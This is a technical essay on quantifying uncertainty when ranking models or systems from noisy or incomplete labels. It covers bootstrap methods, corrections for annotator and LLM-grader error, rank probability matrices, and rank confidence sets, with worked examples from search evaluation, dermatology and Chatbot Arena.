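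Wein and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated models using settings taken from real data, a collection of social media comments that five annotators had each rated for toxicity. For two equal models, the error was 0.0001 when they kept all the responses and 0.10 when they kept only the first.

The figures make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because each is the best result over several scoring measures and a researcher with a real test would not know which measure to pick. Counting the items on which each model came closer to the human average was the most accurate measure in the simulation when the models differed, but it was off by at least 0.087 when they were equal. Wein and colleagues consider large errors less harmful when the models are equal because the p-values are high anyway. They simulated only normally distributed responses.

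The poor results with one response could come from noise or from bias in the single-label bootstrap, and the table does not separate the two. A test with a fifth as many responses gives a noisier estimate whatever the method. Still, a single-label bootstrap can clearly be far off for close models. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) argues that nearly all significance tests used in AI evaluation measure only the variation between items and miss the variation between responses. This is only partly true of tests with one label per item, which cannot separate the two kinds of variation but do include both in the total.

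### Correcting a score for known errors

Sometimes the analyst knows how accurate the annotators are, or can find out by having an expert check some of their labels. *Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2017) shows how to use such a check for search engines. It calls the inexpensive annotators "bronze" judges and the expert a "gold" judge.

Their starting point is the formula that Fiedler later used for language-model graders. Here m is the measured share of relevant results and θ the true share, while q₁ is the probability that a bronze judge accepts a relevant result and q₀ the probability that the judge rejects an irrelevant one. Solving the formula for θ gives the corrected score:

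θ = (m + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Goldberg's *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It* explains the method more plainly, using an example of 1,000 images, 70% of which show a pet. The judges recognise 90% of the pets and correctly label 95% of the images without one, so on average they should report pets in 64.5% of the images. The usual 95% margin of error is 3 points, so the interval around 64.5% excludes the true 70%. The correction turns 64.5% back into 70%.

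The corrected score is less precise than the raw one. Write D for the denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1. Applying the law of propagation of uncertainty to the formula gives

u²(θ) = [u²(m) + θ²u²(q₁) + (1 − θ)²u²(q₀)] ÷ D².

Goldberg and colleagues derive the same result in a longer form. There are no covariance terms because the measured score and the two accuracy rates come from independent samples. The uncertainty grows because dividing by D, which is below 1, magnifies any error in the measured score, and because the expert checks only a sample, which adds further error. If the expert checks 200 images with pets and 200 without, the standard error in the pet example rises from 1.5 to 2.6 points.

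For a single score, the larger standard error is worth using. Goldberg and colleagues simulated a search engine for which 40% of the top ten results were relevant, with judges who correctly labeled 90% of the relevant results and 80% of the irrelevant ones. The usual 95% interval contained the true value 5% of the time, while the corrected interval contained it 95% of the time.

When two models are compared, however, correcting both with the same known q₁ and q₀ multiplies the gap and its standard error by the same factor, as dividing by 1 − 2η did earlier, so the p-value stays the same. Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018) add in *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* that a common correction cannot change the order of the two models either. The order can change if judges with different accuracy rates assessed the two models.

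### The eBay comparison

Goldberg and colleagues applied the correction to eBay's search engine, whose ranking of products changes constantly, to find out whether results had improved between two samples of searches taken in January and February 2015. Three outside judges marked each of the top three products for every search as relevant or not. The score was the share of these products that a majority marked relevant.

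The score rose from 62.60% to 63.85%, with a p-value of 0.011, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a real improvement. An in-house expert then checked 143 of the judgments. The judges agreed with the expert on 43 of the 59 relevant products and 67 of the 84 irrelevant ones, so q₁ was about 0.73, q₀ about 0.80 and D about 0.53. The corrected scores were 80.5% and 82.8%. The gap nearly doubled, but each score now had a standard error of about 9 points, and the p-value rose to 0.841. Goldberg and colleagues concluded that ignoring the judges' errors would have led them to see an improvement that was not there.

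This conclusion depends on leaving out a covariance. Goldberg and colleagues combined the two 9-point errors as if they were independent. But nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 143 checked judgments, and both scores use the same estimates of q₁ and q₀. If the check made the judges look less accurate than they were, it pushed both corrected scores up together. With the covariance included, the uncertainty in the corrected gap d is

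u²(d) = [u²(m_A) + u²(m_B)] ÷ D² + d²[u²(q₁) + u²(q₀)] ÷ D².

The last part is tiny because d is small, and the p-value comes to about 0.017. The difference remains significant.

Counting how often the gap changes sign leads to the same conclusion more simply. If each bootstrap round draws one pair of accuracy rates and uses it to correct both scores, the corrected gap has the same sign as the measured gap unless D falls below zero. The estimate of D is about seven standard errors above zero, so this practically never happens. The inversion probability therefore stays at about 0.6%, half of the original p-value.

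The larger uncertainty would be justified if the two samples had different judges with different accuracy rates. Goldberg and colleagues note that the outside company might have changed its judges between the two rounds. But then the analyst would need a separate expert check for each round, because one pooled check would not be enough to correct either score.

The original p-value is also doubtful because its sample sizes, 10,278 and 20,604, count judged products (three for each of the 3,426 and 6,868 searches), while the standard deviations describe scores for whole searches. Counting searches instead makes the p-value about 0.15, before any correction for the judges' errors. The evidence for an improvement was weak mainly because there were too few searches, not because the judges were unreliable.

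Goldberg and colleagues also tried the method on two leading systems from TREC's 2007 Enterprise track, but the labels were too noisy to correct. The systems scored 0.527 and 0.513 on the share of relevant documents in their top 20. The bronze judges had recognised only 17 of the 38 documents that experts judged relevant for one system, and 14 of 50 for the other. In theory, a measured score cannot exceed q₁, since judges who recognise 45% of relevant documents should mark at most 45% of a system's documents as relevant. Both scores exceeded their limits, so the corrected scores came out above 100%. Some of the apparent errors were probably real differences of opinion, and the documents the experts checked may not have been typical.

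### Language models as graders

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. It estimates q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set of answers that people have also graded, and builds confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set. According to the paper, evaluations with language-model graders usually report a score without any interval.

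The intervals can be too wide to use. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several methods for estimating how often one model's answers beat another's, using a random 10% of the data for calibration and repeating the split 1,000 times. The uncorrected estimate was biased, and GPT-4o-mini as grader overstated the win rate of Claude 4 Opus. The 90% intervals from the correction described above, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, always covered the true value but were 0.76 to 0.96 wide. Since a win rate must lie between 0 and 1, these intervals include most of the possible values.

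Prediction-powered inference did better, with intervals 0.35 to 0.44 wide. It takes the average grade over all answers and adds the grader's average error on the answers that people checked:

estimated gap = gap according to the grader + average of (true gap − grader's gap) on the checked items.

This method does not divide by D, so a poor grader does not magnify the noise. A variant called PPI++ also gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they are less reliable.

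Fiedler points out that the two approaches differ in when they need new human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the grader's accuracy rates, so one calibration set can serve every model, provided that those rates are the same for all models. Prediction-powered inference measures the grader's errors on a particular model's answers, so it generally needs new human labels for each new model.

Correcting scores for the grader's errors is of little use for ranking models. A shared correction is valid only if the grader's accuracy rates are the same for every model, and then the order needs no correction. Otherwise the analyst can estimate separate accuracy rates for each model, but this may require dividing by a very small D. For one of the graders in Fiedler's biology test, D was only 0.09 on Gemma, so the correction would multiply any error in Gemma's score by about 11.

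Checking the difference directly is safer but can raise the chance of a flip. In the running example, suppose a language model grades A and B on 1,000 new items and people check another 200. If the grader is wrong on 10% of the discordant items regardless of which model is right, its verdicts alone put B first in 5.5% of tests. Correcting them with the 200 checked items raises this to about 12%, because the small sample adds more noise than the correction removes. Using only the 200 checked items would give about 19%.

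Now suppose the grader is biased in the way described earlier, correct on 75% of the items that only A gets right and on 95% of the items that only B gets right. B then ranks first about 73% of the time using the grader's verdicts alone, and about 17% of the time with the correction. The human check protects against a biased grader, but it makes the comparison noisier when the grader is fair.

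## Can the ranking be averaged over all the labels that might be true?

Resampling uses the labels that annotators recorded, even if some are wrong. Another family of methods treats the true labels as unknown. The analyst assigns a probability to each possible set of true labels, based on the recorded labels and an assumption about how annotators make mistakes, and then ranks the models under each set. The probability of a ranking is the total probability of the sets that produce it.

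Even 100 items with binary labels have 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, about 10³⁰. In practice, the analyst draws a thousand or more labellings at random and counts how often each ranking of the models occurs.

### A small case

The running example started from the true labels and added noise. Here we start from the recorded labels instead. On 100 discordant items, they show A alone right on 60 and B alone right on 40, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. How likely is it that B is actually right on more of these items than A?

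Correcting for the known error rates raises the share of discordant items on which A is right from the recorded 60% to (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 62.5%.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that A is truly right on each item:

- If the label favours A: (0.9 × 0.625) ÷ 0.6 = 93.75%.
- If the label favours B: (0.1 × 0.625) ÷ 0.4 = 15.6%.

On average, A is truly right on 60 × 0.9375 + 40 × 0.156 = 62.5 items, with a standard deviation of about 3. B is truly ahead only if A is truly right on fewer than 50 items, which is more than four standard deviations below the average. The exact probability that B is ahead is about 7 in a million.

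This probability is far smaller than the chance of a flip. If annotators labelled the same 100 items again, the new labels would put B ahead about 0.5% of the time. The chance of a flip is larger because relabelling adds a second round of errors. A's true lead is probably about 25 items, with a standard deviation of 5.9. With new labels, the expected lead would fall to 20 and the standard deviation would rise to 7.6. Most flips in this example would therefore come from errors in the second set of labels, and the first ranking would be correct.

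### What the answer assumes

The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on the share being exactly 62.5%, but 62.5% is an estimate from 100 noisy labels. The calculation also assumes that annotators make mistakes equally often whichever model is right. The table shows how the probability changes under different assumptions, with the recorded result fixed at 60 to 40.

| Wrong labels | Share of items on which A is truly right | Probability that B is truly ahead on these items |
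|---|---|---|
| 10% on all items | Fixed at the estimate, 62.5% | 7 in a million |
| 10% on all items | Any share equally likely beforehand | 0.03% |
| 10% on all items | Fixed at 50% | 0.29% |
| 30% on all items | Fixed at the estimate, 75% | 2 in a billion |
| 30% on all items | Any share equally likely beforehand | About 1% |
| 20% where B is right, none where A is right | Fixed at the estimate, 50% | 42% |

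If the share is fixed, raising the noise rate from 10% to 30% makes the conclusion look more certain, which makes no sense. At 30% noise, a recorded split of 60 to 40 implies a true split of 75 to 25, and the calculation treats this larger lead as certain. Averaging over all the shares that could have produced the labels corrects this, so noisier labels leave more doubt.

The last case is the most worrying because it also has an average noise rate of 10%. All the errors fall on items where B is right, so ten of B's points go to A, and an even split looks like 60 to 40. The recorded labels alone are not enough to distinguish this case from evenly spread errors.

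These probabilities also apply only to the 100 items. The chance that B is better overall on the population those items were drawn from is about 2%, whether the random noise rate is 10% or 30%, because knowing the true labels would not make the sample larger.

### Documents nobody has judged

In search evaluation, many labels are missing because nobody can read every document for every topic. Carterette, Allan and Sitaraman (2006), in *Minimal Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, studied how few judgments are enough to rank a set of systems. They assume that each unjudged document is relevant with probability 0.5, which is equivalent to a label with a 50% noise rate, and that every existing judgment is correct.

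They score systems by average precision (AP), which MAP averages over topics. AP is the average of the precision at each relevant document's rank, where precision is the share of results up to that rank that are relevant. If the only relevant documents are at ranks 1 and 3, AP is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.83.

To handle uncertain documents, Carterette and colleagues rewrite the difference between two systems' scores as a sum over pairs of documents:

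ΔAP = (1/R) × Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if document i is relevant and 0 if not, and R is the number of relevant documents. The sum includes each document paired with itself. The weight cᵢⱼ is 1 divided by the rank of whichever document in the pair is lower in the first system's results, minus the same quantity for the second system.

Each way of filling in the missing judgments gives a value of ΔAP. Carterette and colleagues simulated two ranked lists of 100 documents, filled in the judgments at random 5,000 times, and found that ΔAP closely followed a normal distribution. They also sketch a proof that this holds for long lists. The mean and variance are then enough to calculate the probability that the first system is no better than the second. Judging can stop when this probability falls below 5% or rises above 95%.

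The algorithm also uses these weights to choose which document to judge next. Learning whether a document is relevant does little to separate two systems that both rank it third, but much more if one ranks it first and the other fiftieth. For each document, the algorithm calculates how far the comparison would move if the document were relevant and how far if it were not, multiplies each distance by the probability of that outcome, and keeps the larger product. An annotator then judges the document with the highest value. With more than two systems, the algorithm takes the highest value across all pairs.

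To test the method, Carterette and colleagues had six annotators write 60 topics, then ran the topics on eight systems over about a million news articles. The annotators made 2,200 judgments in two and a half hours. Judging the top 100 documents from every system, as TREC does, would have required 18,537 judgments.

They calculated a confidence for each of the 28 pairs of systems and averaged them. The average was 50% with no judgments, 71% after 250, 90% after 1,000 and 96% at the end. According to the paper, the order was already correct after 250 judgments. The standard for "correct" was the order on 200 older topics with full judgments, and the final order differed from it only in that the two weakest systems were swapped.

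The order of some pairs can be nearly undecided even when the average confidence is 96%. Carterette and colleagues also simulated the method on TREC 2005 topics, using existing judgments. After 2,200 judgments, the average confidence over the 28 pairs was again about 96%, but the confidence in the order of the two weakest systems was only 52%.

Assuming that half the unjudged documents are relevant almost certainly overestimates their relevance. Only 38.5% of the judged documents were relevant, even though the algorithm had favoured documents near the top of the results. The assumption also compresses the scores, with expected MAP ranging only from 0.158 to 0.194 across the eight systems, compared with 0.109 to 0.296 on the older topics. Carterette and colleagues acknowledge that using 0.5 for every document is not optimal. In a later simulation, they added an eighth system to a test built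 from seven and replaced 0.5 with the share of relevant documents found so far. The average confidence rose, probably because of the better estimate.

The method also ignores errors in the existing judgments. One of the researchers checked the annotators' first 271 judgments and agreed with 88%. The 96% is therefore confidence that further judgments would not change the order, assuming the existing ones are right. The formulas would still work if judged documents had probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.1, so the same calculation could cover both missing and noisy labels.

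### Turning votes into probabilities

When several annotators have labelled each item, their votes can replace an assumed noise rate. Suppose the true label is the majority opinion of a large population of annotators, five people drawn from it vote, and every split of opinion in the population is equally likely beforehand. A unanimous vote then matches the population's majority with probability 98%, a four-to-one vote with probability 89%, and a three-to-two vote with probability 66%. When two models disagree on an item, a three-to-two vote adds about 0.31 points to the expected lead of the model that matches the vote, and a unanimous vote adds 0.97.

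Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, use annotators' votes to predict an expert's accuracy. They assume that an expert agrees with the majority label as often as the original annotators did, so an expert should score about 60% on items with a three-to-two vote. They checked this on CheXpert, a test of 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, by scoring three other radiologists against the majority label. The three averaged 63% accuracy where the vote had been three to two, and 95% where it had been close to unanimous.

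These percentages measure how often another expert agrees with the majority vote, not how often the vote is right. They do show that vote shares predict new annotators' labels fairly well, at least in this dataset. Elangovan and colleagues add that an adjudicator who settles a disagreement should count as one more opinion.

Disagreement among radiologists can also change who scores higher. One CheXpert task is to spot support devices, such as tubes. Where the five radiologists who voted on the label agreed, the other three radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were more than 22 points behind. Where the vote was three to two, the other three radiologists' score fell to 0.72, while four AI models averaged 0.76. This doesn't show that the models are better at hard cases, because a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of the right answer.

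Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement instead of as a single total. This shows whether a model's lead comes from items with trustworthy labels. However, the items everyone agrees on may be the easy ones, and the model that does best on them may not do best on difficult ones.

### Dermatologists' lists of diagnoses

When doctors cannot be certain, they often write a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions in order of likelihood, sometimes with ties. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, studied a test with 419 possible skin conditions, in which several dermatologists had written such a list for each case.

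The usual way to get a single label from these lists is inverse rank normalisation. A doctor's first choice gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Tied conditions share the weight of their rank. The analyst adds up the weights from all the doctors, divides by the total, and uses the condition with the largest share as the label.

In one case, six dermatologists disagreed about whether a photograph showed a hemangioma, which the study classes as medium risk, or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The weights were 33% for hemangioma and 27% for melanoma, so the official label was hemangioma. But five of the six doctors listed melanoma, and only four listed hemangioma.

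Stutz and colleagues replace the single label with a probability distribution, in three steps:

1. Draw a set of probabilities for the conditions, which they call plausibilities, from the sets that could have led the doctors to write these lists.
2. Take the condition with the highest plausibility as the label for the case, and score each classifier against the labels drawn for all the cases.
3. Repeat 1,000 times, and report the average score and its spread.

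The first step needs a model of how doctors write their lists, and the study compares two. Probabilistic inverse rank normalisation treats the shares from the usual method as vote counts and draws plausibilities around them. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that each doctor picks conditions one at a time, without repeats, with a probability proportional to their plausibility. Both have a reliability setting for how much the analyst trusts the doctors. The higher the setting, the less the plausibilities vary between draws, and at infinite reliability the first model gives the usual single label.

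In the hemangioma case, two classifiers each named three likely conditions. Both included hemangioma, so both would count as correct under the standard test, but only the second included melanoma. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the most plausible condition was among the first classifier's three in 70% of draws and among the second's in 100%. Under the other model, the figures were 52% and 99%.

At least a quarter of the test cases had a significantly uncertain label. At a medium reliability setting, the share of cases in which a classifier's three answers included the label differed by up to four percentage points between the best and worst draws. Standard labels usually gave higher scores than the average over the draws.

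Both classifiers in a comparison are scored against the same drawn labels, so a four-point spread in one classifier's score does not mean that the gap between the two is equally uncertain. An analyst can find the probability of each order by ranking all the classifiers within each draw and counting how often each order occurs.

Stutz and colleagues found that the order of their four classifiers changed when they scored more than the top diagnosis. Their stricter measure counts a classifier's two or three answers as correct only if they are exactly the two or three most plausible conditions. Scores fell sharply under this measure. Part of the reordering comes from a change in what the test measures, not from label noise.

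The results also depended on the model of the doctors. The two models largely agreed about which cases were uncertain (correlation 0.9), but they could differ a lot on individual cases and gave different scores. Stutz and colleagues consider the Plackett–Luce model more suitable because the other model treats ties unintuitively. They don't claim to know the right reliability setting, and they recommend reporting results over a range of settings when there is no good basis for choosing one.

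Both models assume that the doctors' lists are independent given the plausibilities. If a misleading photograph led all the doctors to make the same mistake, their agreement would still count as strong evidence in both models. The calculation also uses only the lists, not the image, so it cannot distinguish a clear case from an ambiguous one on which the doctors happened to agree. If the model is wrong, even an unlimited number of doctors might not lead to the right diagnosis. Stutz and colleagues reply that a majority vote also relies on assumptions, but unstated ones.

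*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also applied the method to CIFAR-10, using about 50 annotators per image. The most plausible label was less than 99% certain for 178 of the 10,000 test images, or 1.8%. Improvements in the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 had often been much smaller than this, at below 0.2 percentage points.

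### Statistically significant and wrong

Rashidi, Zobel and Moffat (2023) apply this approach to search evaluation in *The Impact of Judgment Variability on the Consistency of Offline Effectiveness Measures*. They treat recorded relevance judgments as perfect judgments plus errors, with error rates that can be adjusted to represent different kinds of judge. They then examine which true scores are possible, given the scores calculated from the flawed judgments.

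They found that even moderate error rates can put two systems in the wrong order with a statistically significant difference between them. Significance tests usually assume the labels are correct and check whether the difference could come from the choice of topics. In the earlier example of labels biased against the better model, a test with 10,000 items would find the worse model significantly better nearly half the time.

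Rashidi and colleagues found that AP and nDCG were more fragile than RBP, although all three failed at moderate error rates. A likely reason is that AP and nDCG, unlike RBP, also depend on relevant documents that a system never returned.

This is consistent with Voorhees's finding that system rankings barely change when the assessors change, since comparing assessors could not reveal errors they shared. Rashidi and colleagues compare the measured ranking with the ranking under assumed true judgments. This can reveal the effect of shared errors, but only if the assumed error model is realistic.

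They conclude that researchers need to know their judges' likely error rates to interpret a result. The duplicate documents in TREC's files give some idea of how often assessors contradict themselves, but not of how often they make the same mistake twice.

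## How does doubt about pairs become doubt about a whole ranking?

A ranking of ten models is entirely correct only if all 45 pairs of models are in the right order. It is enough for each model to outscore the one that is truly next below it, because if those nine pairs are in the right order, the other 36 must be too.

If a test had a 5% chance of reversing each of those nine neighbouring pairs, and the errors were independent, the whole order would be right with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

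Errors in neighbouring pairs are not quite independent, because the pairs share a model. If the third-best model gets a lucky score, it is more likely to overtake the second and less likely to fall behind the fourth. Two neighbouring errors therefore rarely happen in the same test, so more tests contain at least one error. If the ten scores have independent errors of equal size, the whole order is right about 62% of the time.

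However the errors are related, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound). With nine neighbouring pairs, each wrong 5% of the time, that sum is 45%, so the whole order is right at least 55% of the time. It is right at most 95% of the time, because one wrong pair makes the whole order wrong. To lower the bound on the chance of any error to 5%, each pair could have an error probability of at most 0.56%, which takes about 2.4 times as many items.

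The bound can be much too high if only first place matters. Suppose the best model has nine equally good rivals, and each has a 5% chance of beating it. The bound is again 45%. But when the best model gets an unlucky score, it often falls behind several rivals at once, and the bound counts each of those losses separately. If the models' scores have independent errors of equal size, the best model loses first place in about 23% of tests.

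### The rank probability matrix

The error probabilities are unknown on a real test, but the paired bootstrap can estimate them for a whole table as easily as for one pair. Pernot and Savin summarise the result in a rank probability matrix. In every bootstrap round, they score and rank all the methods on the drawn items. The matrix gives the share of rounds in which each method held each rank.

Each row of the matrix belongs to one method and adds up to 100%. If the ranking is firm, each row has nearly all its weight on a single rank, and the large values form a diagonal line. Where methods are hard to separate, their weight spreads over several ranks and forms a block around the diagonal.

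The matrix for the 222 molecules and nine chemistry methods has both certain and uncertain ranks. B97-1, CAM-B3LYP and PBE0, which the inversion probabilities could not separate, share the top ranks. PBE is firmly eighth and BH&HLYP firmly ninth, with average errors of 2.8 and 4.8 kcal/mol. No other method has an average error above 1.6. BLYP and PW86PBE both have an average error of 1.6, and their order is uncertain too.

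How uncertain the ranking is depends on the score used to rank the methods. Ranking by the error that a method exceeds on only 5% of molecules puts B97-1 clearly first, while ranking by how often a method beats the others on individual molecules puts CAM-B3LYP clearly first.

The uncertainty of a ranking also depends on the number of items and methods. Pernot and Savin ranked 15 methods for predicting the band gap, an electronic property, by their average error on 471 materials. When they cut the set at random to 235 materials and then to 100, the same two methods stayed in the top two places, but the order below them became less certain with each cut.

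In another dataset, with only 41 chemical reactions, ten methods each came with an older and a newer correction for weak attractive forces. It was mostly clear which version of each method was better. But when Pernot and Savin ranked all 20 versions together, two shared the lead, two were clearly last, and the order of the rest was uncertain. Ranking only the ten newer versions made the top and bottom somewhat clearer, but not the middle.

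Pernot and Savin developed the matrix from a study by Proppe and Reiher (2017), who used the bootstrap to ask which of about a dozen methods was best at predicting isomer shifts, which are measured by a type of gamma-ray spectroscopy. The test had only 39 data points. At least three methods were plausible candidates for first place, with PBE0 slightly ahead.

Organisers of medical image contests use similar plots. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, simulated two contests, each with five algorithms and 50 test cases. In one, the algorithms' scores did not overlap. In the other, all the scores came from the same distribution, so any differences were due to chance. Both contests produced the same ranking, but bootstrapping distinguished them. Every resampled ranking in the first contest matched the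 original (τ = 1), while τ varied widely in the second.

### Why the bootstrap is overconfident about close models

Hall and Miller (2009) showed in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that when some competitors are tied or nearly tied, the bootstrap's estimate of how ranks vary generally does not become correct as the number of test cases grows. Wiesenfarth and colleagues later described the bootstrap as consistent, meaning that this estimate does become correct.

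Resampled scores vary around the models' observed scores, not their true scores. Two equally good models should each come first in half of all tests, but one of them will nearly always have scored a little higher in the real test, and resampling keeps that lead on average. If the lead is 1.6 standard errors, that model comes first in about 95% of the resampled tests, even though it is no better than the other.

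Over many tests of two equally good models, the share of rounds the first one wins is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. In one test out of ten, one of the two wins at least 95% of the rounds. A larger test does not make this less common, because the lead a model gets by chance shrinks only as fast as the standard error. A p-value should behave this way, so the ranking inversion probability is still a sound basis for testing whether two models differ, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would change places.

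With more models, the bootstrap's ranks are both off-centre and too concentrated. Hall and Miller consider five equally good competitors. Each should hold every rank a fifth of the time, which gives an average rank of 3 and a variance of 2. If one of them scores one standard error too high and the others score exactly as they should, the bootstrap gives the high scorer an average rank of 1.95 and a variance of 1.4.

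They propose drawing fewer items in each round, m out of n. Smaller samples give noisier scores, so a lead that arose by chance shrinks by a factor of √(m/n) when measured in standard errors of the resampled scores. A real difference of fixed size still stands out if m is large enough. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, where five variables tied for the top and five for the bottom, drawing 300 observations per round gave rank distributions closer to the correct ones than drawing 1,000.

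Drawing fewer items per round also makes real differences look less certain. On the 1,000-item test where only model A is right on 58 items and only B on 42, B comes first in 5.4% of ordinary bootstrap rounds, with ties split evenly. Drawing only 300 items per round raises this to about 19%. Hall and Miller choose the number of items per round, m, so that the probability of each pair's order under resampling matches its estimated true probability. They first shrink the observed gaps so that small ones count as ties, and they acknowledge that the amount of shrinking is partly arbitrary. The method can still fail for a pair whose gap is too small to stand out in m items but too large to count as a tie in the full test of n items.

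Hall and Miller also ranked 75 secondary schools in New South Wales by the share of final exams in which pupils earned a credit. With the standard bootstrap, the 95% intervals for a school's rank averaged more than 14 places wide. Drawing 35.5% of each school's exams instead made the intervals 58% wider, and the widest covered 81% of the places.

Pernot and Savin knew of this problem but kept the standard bootstrap, because the best number of items to draw, m, differs from problem to problem. When they drew a third of the items in one small dataset, with 21 materials and six methods, the ranks became slightly more uncertain, but the same method stayed firmly first. The choice of m would matter most when methods are nearly tied.

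### Rank sets

Economists who rank schools, countries and neighbourhoods have the same problem, and some prefer a guarantee to an estimate. They build a rank set, which lists the ranks a competitor may hold and should include the true rank in at least, say, 95% of repeated tests. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) show in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* that the bootstrap of ranks does not meet this standard when there are more than two competitors. They note that the OECD has used such a bootstrap to report a "range of ranks" for countries in its PISA school tests.

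Their own construction starts from the differences between scores and never resamples ranks. They explain it with an example that ranks five US commuting zones (areas where people live and work) by a measure of how well children from poorer families do as adults.

| Commuting zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error | 95% rank set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
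| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

To find Trenton's rank set, Mogstad and colleagues compute a confidence interval for the difference between Trenton and each of the other four zones. They make the intervals wide enough that all four contain the true differences with 95% probability. The interval for Trenton minus Linton lies entirely below zero, so they place Linton above Trenton. The interval for Trenton minus Albany lies entirely above zero, so they place Albany below Trenton. The intervals for Gordon and Jordan include zero, so either zone could rank above or below Trenton. Trenton's rank set is therefore 2, 3 and 4.

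In general, with p competitors, the rank set runs from

1 + (number shown to be better) to p − (number shown to be worse).

The set is guaranteed to contain the true rank whenever all the intervals contain the true differences, because every order inferred from the intervals is then correct.

Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe how to find the right width for the intervals. The analyst simulates many sets of random errors with the same variances and covariances as the scores, divides every difference in each set by its standard error, and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the multiplier for the intervals. Because the simulation includes the covariances, the intervals keep the precision gained by scoring models on the same items.

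The multiplier depends on how many comparisons must hold at once. For a single pair it is 1.96. If ten models' scores have independent errors of equal size, the multiplier is 2.69 for the rank set of one model chosen in advance, which involves nine comparisons. It is 3.16 for the rank sets of all ten models, which involve all 45 pairs. In the earlier example, where the lead had a standard error of 10 items, the 3.16 multiplier means A would need to lead B by about 32 items instead of 20.

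Anyone who looks at the results before choosing a model needs the wider sets, which are built for all the models together and remain valid whichever model they pick. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point for language models, explaining that sets built for one model at a time can fail if readers pick a model because of its rank.

Rank sets can also answer the narrower question of which competitors might be among the best. In the table, only Linton can be first, but four zones can be among the top two. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) classifies a model as certainly in the top K if even its worst possible rank is K or better, certainly outside it if even its best possible rank is worse than K, and unresolved otherwise.

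Mogstad and colleagues found that the top and bottom of the PISA tables were fairly reliable, and so was a ranking of the 50 most populous commuting zones. Their confidence sets were much less informative for rankings of all the commuting zones, or of smaller areas such as counties and Census tracts. A housing experiment in the Seattle area helped families move to tracts whose estimated mobility was in the top third for the county, but Mogstad and colleagues show that a tract may have been in the top third only by chance.

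The 95% guarantee for these sets is approximate and relies on large samples. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives an exact version for polls in which each person chooses one party. To compare two parties, the method uses only the people who chose one of them and computes how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. It then tightens the threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

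The same approach works for models on a test with two-way labels, with discordant items replacing the voters. Suppose we compare ten models and each pair has 100 discordant items. Testing both directions for all 45 pairs makes 90 tests, so the first pair to be separated would need a p-value below 0.05/90. That takes a split of at least 67 to 33, and the 58-to-42 split in the earlier example falls well short of it. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) uses simulation to extend such guarantees to a much broader class of statistical models.

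### A few human votes and many from a model

All these sets describe the ranking that the recorded labels would produce on average. If a language model supplies the labels, that ranking may differ from the one people would give. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, combine a few human verdicts with many from a language model to build rank sets for the human ranking.

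Each model's score is its win rate, the probability that people prefer its answer to that of a randomly chosen rival. PPI++, a variant of prediction-powered inference, estimates the win rates and gives less weight to an unreliable grader.

The next step is to build a confidence region for all the win rates at once. With 12 models, the region is an ellipsoid in 12 dimensions that contains the true win rates with, for example, 95% probability. If model A's win rate is higher than model B's everywhere in the ellipsoid, A ranks above B. Counting the pairs ordered this way gives the rank sets, as it did for the commuting zones.

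The ellipsoid is conservative. For 12 models and 95% confidence, it ranks one model above another only if their win rates differ by at least about 4.6 standard errors. A union bound over the 66 pairs would require only about 3.4, so the same data could support smaller rank sets.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena. Filtering left 14,947 comparisons among 12 models, each with one human vote and verdicts from three graders, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 6,336 comparisons, or 96 per pair of models. They built reference rank sets from the human votes on all 6,336. Their method used one grader's verdicts on all 6,336 but only 990 of the human votes.

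With GPT-4 as the only judge, the ranks looked more certain than with the combined method, but they often differed from the human ranks. The rank that appeared most often in a model's sets differed from the reference for seven of the 12 models, including the top two, but for only three when the 990 human votes were added. Combining the votes with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, though not with GPT-3.5, gave a better balance between small sets and agreement with the reference than using the 990 votes alone.

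The true ranking was unknown, so the reference stood in for it. Using the reference favours the combined method somewhat, because it included the 990 votes that method used. The guarantee assumes that people vote honestly and that the queries and votes come from the same fixed distributions. Chatzi and colleagues note that the sets may be large and overlapping when there are few comparisons, and that the number of human votes needed grows with the square of the number of models.

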